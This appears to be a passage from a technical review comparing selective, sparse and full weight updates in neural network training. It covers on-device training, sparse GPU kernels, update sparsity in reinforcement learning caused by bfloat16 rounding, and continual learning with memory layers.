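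*TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) summarizes results for one of the networks. Selective updates reached about 72% accuracy with 138 KB of extra memory. Updating the last 36 layers reached 70% with 545 KB, and updating only those layers' biases reached 64% with 134 KB. In a test of detecting people in pictures, Lin and colleagues' system reached 89.1% with 206 KB, compared with 88.7% for the same network trained on a server.

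Their reported speed-up of 23 to 25 times is relative to a full update that uses slower code. The full update's time is an estimate because it doesn't fit on the chip. By the count above, skipping products could explain a factor of 3 at most, so most of the speed-up must come from the faster code.

Lin and colleagues also had to correct the gradients for the number format. Microcontrollers store each weight W as an 8-bit integer, W/s, where s is a small scaling factor. The gradient for the stored weight is s times the ordinary gradient, so the ratio of weight size to gradient size is multiplied by 1/s². This is the same rescaling problem that changes layer rankings without changing the network, and here it is large enough to disrupt training. Average accuracy on eight datasets was 73.3% with 32-bit numbers and 64.9% with 8-bit ones. Dividing each gradient by s² raised the 8-bit accuracy to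 73.5%. Adam reached 71.8% without the correction but needed three times as much memory.

### Choosing on the device

Lin and colleagues search for their schedule in advance on a server, and the device uses it for every task. TinyTrain selects layers on the device for each new task. It sums the Fisher scores of a layer's channels and divides the sum by the layer's number of weights and its number of multiplications, each relative to the largest layer. It then adds layers, highest score first, until it reaches a memory limit of around 1 MB or a computation limit of, for example, 15% of the full amount.

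Kwon and colleagues tested it on nine image datasets with only a few examples per class. The table shows average accuracy and the memory used by the backward pass.

| Network | Full update | Lin and colleagues' method | TinyTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 66.9%, 906 MB | 64.3%, 1.43 MB | 69.3%, 0.89 MB |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.7%, 1,049 MB | 64.0%, 2.08 MB | 65.6%, 1.06 MB |
| ProxylessNAS | 65.0%, 857 MB | 64.7%, 1.74 MB | 68.3%, 0.78 MB |

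TinyTrain's headline claim of using up to 1,098 times less memory than full training is misleading, because the full updates used batches of 100 images and the selective methods used one image at a time. If memory grows in proportion to batch size, a full update on one image would need about 9 to 10 MB, and TinyTrain would use roughly a tenth of that. Kwon and colleagues used the larger batch because full updates were much less accurate with smaller ones. TinyTrain needed 1.6 to 2.2 times less memory than Lin and colleagues' method, which was tested with the same batch size.

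TinyTrain took about 10 minutes on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2, a small computer with 512 MB of memory, while full training took two hours. Its backward pass takes about seven times fewer multiplications than full training's, but the forward pass is the same, so a whole step takes only about 2.3 times fewer. That explains only part of the roughly twelvefold difference in time. Much of the rest probably comes from the full update needing more memory than the computer has.

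Dividing the Fisher score by the number of weights and multiplications changed accuracy little. With the same memory limit, the Fisher score alone gave accuracies of 69.2%, 64.3% and 68.2% on the three networks, while choosing the layers with the largest weights gave 67.9%, 62.5% and 62.6%.

The two groups disagree about whether it matters which channels are updated. Lin and colleagues updated a quarter of the channels in the last two blocks, and accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points whether they chose the channels with the largest weights, the smallest weights or at random. Kwon and colleagues found that updating channels chosen by Fisher score gave accuracy 1.9 to 2.5 points higher on average than updating random ones. Kwon's group used much smaller training sets, which may make the choice matter more.

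Li and Chang (2025), in *Dynamic Gradient Sparse Update for Edge Training*, train a random fifth of the channels in each of the last 42 layers of a MobileNetV2, which requires no measurements on the device. The selection stays fixed for the first 10 of the 50 passes through the data, changes regularly until pass 30 and then stays fixed again. They chose many layers with few channels each because training a fifth of the channels in the last 40 layers gave much higher accuracy than training the last 4 layers with the same memory.

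| Layers trained on CIFAR-10 | Extra memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.8% |
| Only the final classifier | almost 0 | 59.3% |
| A fifth of the channels, fixed | 0.25 MB | 84.3% |
| A fifth of the channels, redrawn | 0.25 MB | 85.8% |
| Full update | 2.5 MB | 90.3% |

Redrawing the channels gained 1.5 points without using more memory. Cutting memory tenfold still lost 4.6 points compared with a full update. The claim that only 2% of the weights need updating depends partly on an earlier step, in which Li and Chang set 92% of the weights to zero.

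They also tried using gradients to choose which layers to freeze. Layers with small gradient sums became candidates, and the memory saved by freezing them went to layers with large sums. This method didn't consistently beat the fixed choice, because the ranking of the layers by gradient sum kept changing from one step to the next.

### Why scattered zeros rarely speed up a GPU

Updating whole layers or channels involves fewer or smaller matrices, which a GPU multiplies at full speed. Updating individually chosen weights leaves zeros scattered through the matrix of updates. Most software still computes the whole matrix product, then multiplies the result by a mask of zeros and ones, which takes slightly more work than a full update. To skip the zeros, the program must look up the position of every remaining number, and GPUs read scattered numbers much more slowly than long blocks of neighbouring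 ones.

If the network's weights are dense and only the updates are sparse, even perfect software can skip only one of the three products in training, the weight-gradient product, so the speedup is at most 1.5x. Making the weights sparse too shrinks all three products.

*SparseProp* (Nikdan, Pegolotti and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use weight sparsity on ordinary CPUs. It stores only the nonzero weights and their positions. For each weight, it loads the values for eight examples from the batch at once, because every example uses the same weight. Two instructions then pass the error signal down and add to that weight's gradient. The zeros can be anywhere in the weight matrix because the eight values are adjacent in memory.

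With 95% of the weights at zero, the backward operations ran 3.6 times faster, compared with an ideal speed-up of 20 times. Whole training runs gained less. Fine-tuning an already sparse network was up to 1.85 times faster. Training a sparse network from scratch was up to 1.4 times faster, but with a moderate loss of accuracy.

Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026), in *Beyond Masked Sparsity*, built SNACK, a comparable layer for GPUs. It computes the gradient δ_i·x_j only where a weight exists and never builds the full matrix. The table shows one training iteration of a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, with a batch size of four.

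| Weights at zero | Full matrix with mask | SNACK |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,086 µs, 4.4 GB | 484 µs, 1.2 GB |
| 95% | 1,086 µs, 4.1 GB | 255 µs, 0.9 GB |
| 99% | 1,085 µs, 4.4 GB | 64 µs, 0.7 GB |

A dense layer takes 497 µs and uses 4.2 GB, so the mask more than doubles the time. SNACK is much faster than the masked version at every level of sparsity, but at 90% zeros it is hardly faster than the dense layer. The paper's headline figure of 3.7 times faster than dense at 90% zeros doesn't match this table, and may come from smaller batches.

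SNACK stores three numbers for every nonzero weight (its value, row and column). If all three take equal space, SNACK uses less memory than a dense matrix only when more than two thirds of the weights are zero.

SNACK saved memory but slowed training in a complete language model. Badour and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which only the feed-forward layers were sparse. With 99% of those weights at zero, peak memory was 1.4 GB, compared with 2.0 GB for the dense model and 2.3 GB with a mask, but a step took 71 milliseconds instead of 40. At 90% zeros, a step took 127 milliseconds. The sparse models were also much worse, with perplexities of 77 at 90% zeros and 130 at 99%, against 30 for the dense model. They present the result as a way to fit training onto small graphics cards, not to speed it up.

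## The case for updating everything, and what selection loses

Selective updates lose the progress that the skipped layers would have made. Whether that matters depends mostly on how much the network still has to learn, so a method that works well in fine-tuning can fail when training starts from random weights.

### What each layer adds

By the small-step estimate η‖g‖², updating any layer with a non-zero gradient lowers the loss.

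Selective updates often give up more progress than they save in computation. In a network of 24 linear layers with equal sizes and gradient norms, training 12 scattered layers takes 60 of the 72 matrix products in a full update, or 83%, but halves the estimated fall in the loss. Those 12 layers would have to account for more than 83% of the summed squared gradient norms to make more progress per product than a full update.

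That threshold assumes the same learning rate for both, but training fewer layers can allow a higher rate. Chen and colleagues found that the best rate for training the last k blocks of a language model fell as 1/k. If that holds here, 12 layers could train at twice the rate of all 24 and match their estimated progress. In the lower-precision runs, the best rate fell only as 1/√k. With that scaling, 12 layers would make about 71% of the progress for 83% of the products.

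Adam weakens the case for selection, because the layers' expected contributions differ less when small gradients get relatively large steps.

Freezing a layer can also limit what the other layers can learn. The earlier example network outputs v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃) with b = (1, 1, 0), while the correct function is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. If b is frozen, the output is v·(x₁ + x₂) for any v, so the network can't learn about x₃ however much data it gets. Updating every layer lets the network learn about x₃ without anyone knowing in advance which layer has to change, provided there are enough data to correct the side effects of the full update.

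### Training from scratch

The question is hardest in pre-training, when a language model learns from random starting weights. In the MISA paper, Liu and colleagues pre-trained two small language models for 52,000 steps on 2.75 billion tokens, updating only some of the weights at a time. They updated the embedding and output layers at every step. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

| Weights trained at a time | 130M parameters | 350M parameters | Memory, 350M |
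|---|---|---|---|
| All (Adam) | 24.63 | 21.30 | 13.58 GB |
| 25% | 23.81 | 22.11 | 11.63 GB |
| 3% | 36.07 | 30.62 | 9.99 GB |

Training 25% at a time was slightly better than full updates on the smaller model and slightly worse on the larger one. Training 3% raised perplexity by about 45% on both, though it had come within 0.1 points of full updates when the group fine-tuned Llama 3 for commonsense questions. Liu and colleagues infer that many gradients in full updates are redundant. That may be true of three quarters of them at this scale, but clearly not of 97%.

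The small win at 130 million parameters also depends on how well the researchers tuned Adam. *AdamPM* (2026), a paper on reducing Adam's memory use, warns that comparisons with memory-saving optimizers need a well-tuned Adam. Its method updates every weight but pools Adam's averages of squared gradients. This cuts the memory for those averages by 87.5% or 93.75% without noticeably hurting pre-training of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the memory that selection saves can therefore be saved without skipping any updates.

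Nobody appears to have published a test of layer selection in pre-training at the scale of today's large models. Fine-tuning tests go up to 72 billion parameters, about 200 times the size of the larger model pre-trained with MISA. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes LISA and similar methods as ways to adapt pre-trained models rather than to train models from scratch.

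Selective updates have done better in continued pre-training, in which an already trained model learns from a large new body of text. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026), training the shallow layers (near the input) and freezing the deep layers (near the output) beat full updates on two Chinese-language knowledge tests, C-Eval and CMMLU. The opposite arrangement did worse. The paper's explanation is that the deep layers carry out tasks and are best left undisturbed. Kumar and colleagues' gradient ranking also assigned most updates to the early blocks. But the model already had most of its knowledge, so continued pre-training is closer to fine-tuning than to training from scratch.

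### Comparison by setting

The gap between selective and full updates varies with the setting. The figures below are accuracies unless marked otherwise.

| Setting | Method and task | Selective | Full update | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | MISA at 25%, 350M language model | perplexity 22.11 | perplexity 21.30 | Equal steps |
| From scratch | RigL, 90% of weights zero, ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.8% | Equal steps, 0.10 of the computation |
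| From scratch | RigL, five times as many steps | 75.7% | 76.8% | 0.52 of the computation |
| From scratch | SmartFRZ, ImageNet | 76.80% | 76.89% | 20% less time |
| Fine-tuning, 50,000 images | SmartFRZ, CIFAR-100 | 81.73% | 81.68% | 29% less time |
| Fine-tuning, 50,000 images | Li and Chang's random channels, CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 90.3% | Equal passes, a tenth of the memory |
| Fine-tuning, 62 images | Last three blocks, FMoW, SGD | 44.9% | 38.9% | Best block group for the task |
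| Continual learning, 1,000 facts | Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% loss of old ability | 89% loss | Similar learning of new facts |

In training from scratch, SmartFRZ, which trains every layer until it has converged, lost the least accuracy. Methods that leave most of the network untrained at any time lose more. In fine-tuning on a large dataset, SmartFRZ matched full updates, but Li and Chang's method, which has a far tighter memory limit, did not.

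On small datasets, surgical fine-tuning sometimes beat full updates by several points, although the advantage shrank with AdamW and with more data. Few studies give selective and full updates equal computing time. When *Aletheia* did so, LoRA in half the layers ended with a 10 to 18% higher loss than LoRA in every layer.

### Few stored weights change in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides striking evidence that a network can improve while most of its weights stay the same. A language model produces answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this training and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. The figure was 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, which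 trains on given answers.

All the models were trained with full updates, which compute every gradient, so nobody selected these weights. The changes were spread evenly over the layers, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. Skipping unchanged layers would therefore not have saved work.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of all other weights to zero.

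| Training method | All weights | Only the weights that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, average of five tests | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| PRIME, MATH500 | 69.8% | 72.2% |

DPO learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME rewards intermediate steps as well as results. The restricted runs did slightly better than the full runs, though PRIME's 2.4-point gain amounts to only 12 of 500 problems. Between 90 and 94% of the weights ended up the same as in the full run, and all of them agreed to within 10⁻⁴. Agreement to within 10⁻⁴ is a weak test, because at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, Adam would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far.

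The experiment doesn't save compute, since finding the subnetwork took a complete training run with full updates. A subnetwork from one run might be partly reusable in another, though, because subnetworks from two random seeds shared about 60% of their weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The experiment also lacked a control that trained the same number of randomly chosen weights.

### How much of the figure is rounding

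The 68.5% minimum depends on the definition of "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the share of unchanged weights in one model fell from 80.8% to 52.5%. Their appendix also lists a model with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged at the 10⁻⁵ tolerance.

The number format matters more. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about three significant digits. Near 1/64 (about 0.0156), the next larger representable number is 0.00012 away, so a weight has to grow by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, Adam needs about 20 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far. The threshold is roughly the weight's size divided by 256, so larger weights need larger changes.

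Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, but about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where small changes add up until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value.

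Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same in a 30-billion-parameter model in *SparseRL-Sync*. In one run, 99.5% of the 32-bit weights changed at each step, but after conversion to lower precision, 2.4% of the values changed in the standard 16-bit format, 0.6% in bfloat16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. More than 94% of the weight matrices and vectors still contained at least one changed value, so skipping whole matrices or vectors would save little.

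More of the hidden changes become visible over a full training run. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall towards about 80% during PRIME training, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a similar decline in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The most direct test is in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which repeated its training with 32-bit weights. The models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

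Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) agree that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it isn't the whole cause. Using a stricter test for equality, they found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. In one block, the overlap between runs was 55 to 60%, compared with the 37 to 47% expected by chance. When Zhu and colleagues rotated some of a model's weight matrices without changing its output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

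Zhu and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pretrained model steers updates away from its most influential weights. Rounding may also explain part of the overlap. Whatever the data, a small weight needs a smaller update to change after rounding, and they found more changes than expected among small weights. Rotating a matrix changes which entries are small and which are large, so the rotation test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

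The other experiment chose the trainable weights in advance, using only the starting model. Training only the "principal" weights, the half with the largest values in a simplified version of each matrix, gave the worst results. Training the non-principal weights plus the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, closely followed the full run and reached similar accuracy. This selection doesn't need a full run first, but training only scattered weights rarely saves computation on a GPU.

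The rounding effect is more useful for communication. The machines that generate a model's answers use the bfloat16 weights, so a trainer can send them only the values that changed after rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky cut this traffic more than a hundredfold, and the receiving machines could still reconstruct the weights exactly. The trainer still computes and applies a full update at every step.

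### Does changing fewer weights preserve old abilities?

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' 32-bit runs are evidence against this. To find a better predictor of forgetting, Shenfeld's team took a small image network that could already recognize clothes and trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. The size of the weight change explained 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on the measure, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, explained 96%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

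The number of changed weights is an unreliable measure of how much a network's outputs change. In the rescaled three-weight chain, two weights can change without affecting any output, while doubling w3 alone doubles every output.

Freezing part of a network can still reduce forgetting by limiting how far its outputs move. *HFT* (2024) freezes a random half of the parameters in each round of fine-tuning and reports that the model learns new tasks while keeping its earlier abilities, regardless of which half is trained. *MoFO* (2024) updates only the parameters with the largest momentum in each block and reports that this works better than other ways of filtering. Choosing which layers to train by input-output similarity preserved far more of a model's commonsense knowledge than training LoRA in every layer.

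A fair comparison has to look at learning and forgetting together, because a method that changes nothing also forgets nothing. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) examines both in a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory layer replaces one feed-forward layer. The memory has a million slots, each storing 1,024 trainable numbers. Every token activates 128 slots, and the layer's output is a weighted mixture of their contents.

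Updating every slot that a batch activates would also change slots that the model uses for general purposes, such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots most specific to the new data. They use TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others:

score(i) = (share of the batch's activations that go to slot i) · log((N + 1)/(n_i + 1)).

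N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 of ordinary web text, and n_i is the number of those that activate slot i. Suppose slot A receives 0.5% of the activations in a new batch and is activated by 9 background batches, while slot B receives 2% and is activated by 999. Slot A scores 0.005 · log(1001/10) = 0.023. Slot B scores 0.00002, although it receives four times as many of the new batch's activations.

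Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts, one after another. With sparse memory fine-tuning, they updated the 500 highest-scoring slots each time, about 0.04% of the parameters. They then tested the model's older knowledge on the NaturalQuestions question set. The score fell by 89% after full updates, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned at least as much of the new material with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

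Two controls show that the choice of slots mattered. Updating every activated slot taught the model about as much as updating only the selected ones, but caused more forgetting. Choosing the same number of slots by activation count alone also caused more forgetting, and the difference was larger with only 50 slots.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the memory model started with better scores on the older questions and trained with SGD while the other methods used AdamW. Using AdamW for all methods reduced the memory model's advantage but didn't remove it. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing pretrained models and also reports little forgetting. In its experiments, full updates learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

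### Large steps for some weights, small steps for the rest

A full update can treat weights differently. *MGUP* (Chang and Yuan, 2025) takes larger steps on a fixed share of the weights and smaller, non-zero steps on the others. The method responds to a problem with Cautious Optimizers, which skip a weight whenever its latest gradient and its momentum have opposite signs.

Skipping those weights can send training in the wrong direction. Chang and Yuan construct a function of one variable x whose minimum is at −2. Training starts at −0.5, where one batch in every n gives a gradient of n and all the others give −1. The true slope is positive, so x should move left.

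In a simplified version with n = 10, m is a running average of the gradient g, updated as 0.9·m + 0.1·g, and each step moves x by −η·m, without Adam's division. Once the pattern has settled, the large gradient raises m to 0.69. The gradient is −1 in the next nine steps. In the first four, m is still positive (0.52, 0.37, 0.23 and 0.11) and moves x left. In the other five, m is negative and moves x right. The cautious rule skips the four useful steps, because m and the gradient have opposite signs, and keeps the five harmful ones.

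| Rule | Movement towards the minimum over ten steps, divided by η |
|---|---|
| Full update | 1.00 |
| Skip when the signs disagree | −0.23 |
| Double the step when the signs agree, halve it otherwise | 0.16 |
| Skip half of the steps at random | 0.50 on average |

Small steps restore the right direction, but the ordinary full update is still about six times faster here. Random skipping also works because it doesn't favour one kind of gradient over another.

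MGUP multiplies each weight's planned step, before the learning rate, by its gradient and ranks the weights by the result. The top share τ of the weights take steps 1/τ times as large as usual, and the rest take steps τ times as large. At the default τ = ½, half of the weights move twice as far as usual and the other half move half as far. On Adam's first step in the three-weight chain, only w3 gets the larger step, since half of three rounds down to one. With η = 0.1, w3 moves by 0.2 and the others by 0.05. The loss falls to 1.11, while ordinary Adam, with the same total movement, lowers it to 1.30.

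MGUP saves no computation, since it needs every gradient and also has to sort them. Chang and Yuan prove that, with AdamW without weight decay, the average squared gradient norm over T steps shrinks at least as fast as log(T)/√T, up to a constant. The proof assumes a smooth loss and bounded gradients. It also requires the multiplier for the smaller steps to be above zero, because the allowed learning rate shrinks with the cube of that multiplier and reaches zero when the multiplier does. The guarantee is the same however the method chooses which weights get large steps, so it isn't evidence that MGUP's ranking is good.

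The experiments are small. On a 71-million-parameter language model, MGUP trained 1.6 times faster than AdamW at the same learning rate, but with τ = ½ its average step is up to 25% larger, which may explain part of the gain. In fine-tuning RoBERTa, with the learning rate tuned for each method, MGUP averaged 85.15 on seven language tasks and AdamW averaged 84.74. Without RTE, the smallest dataset, the two averages are level. Chang and Yuan also varied the multiplier for the smaller steps from 0 to 0.9 on the 71-million-parameter model. Larger values, which are closer to a full update, generally worked better.
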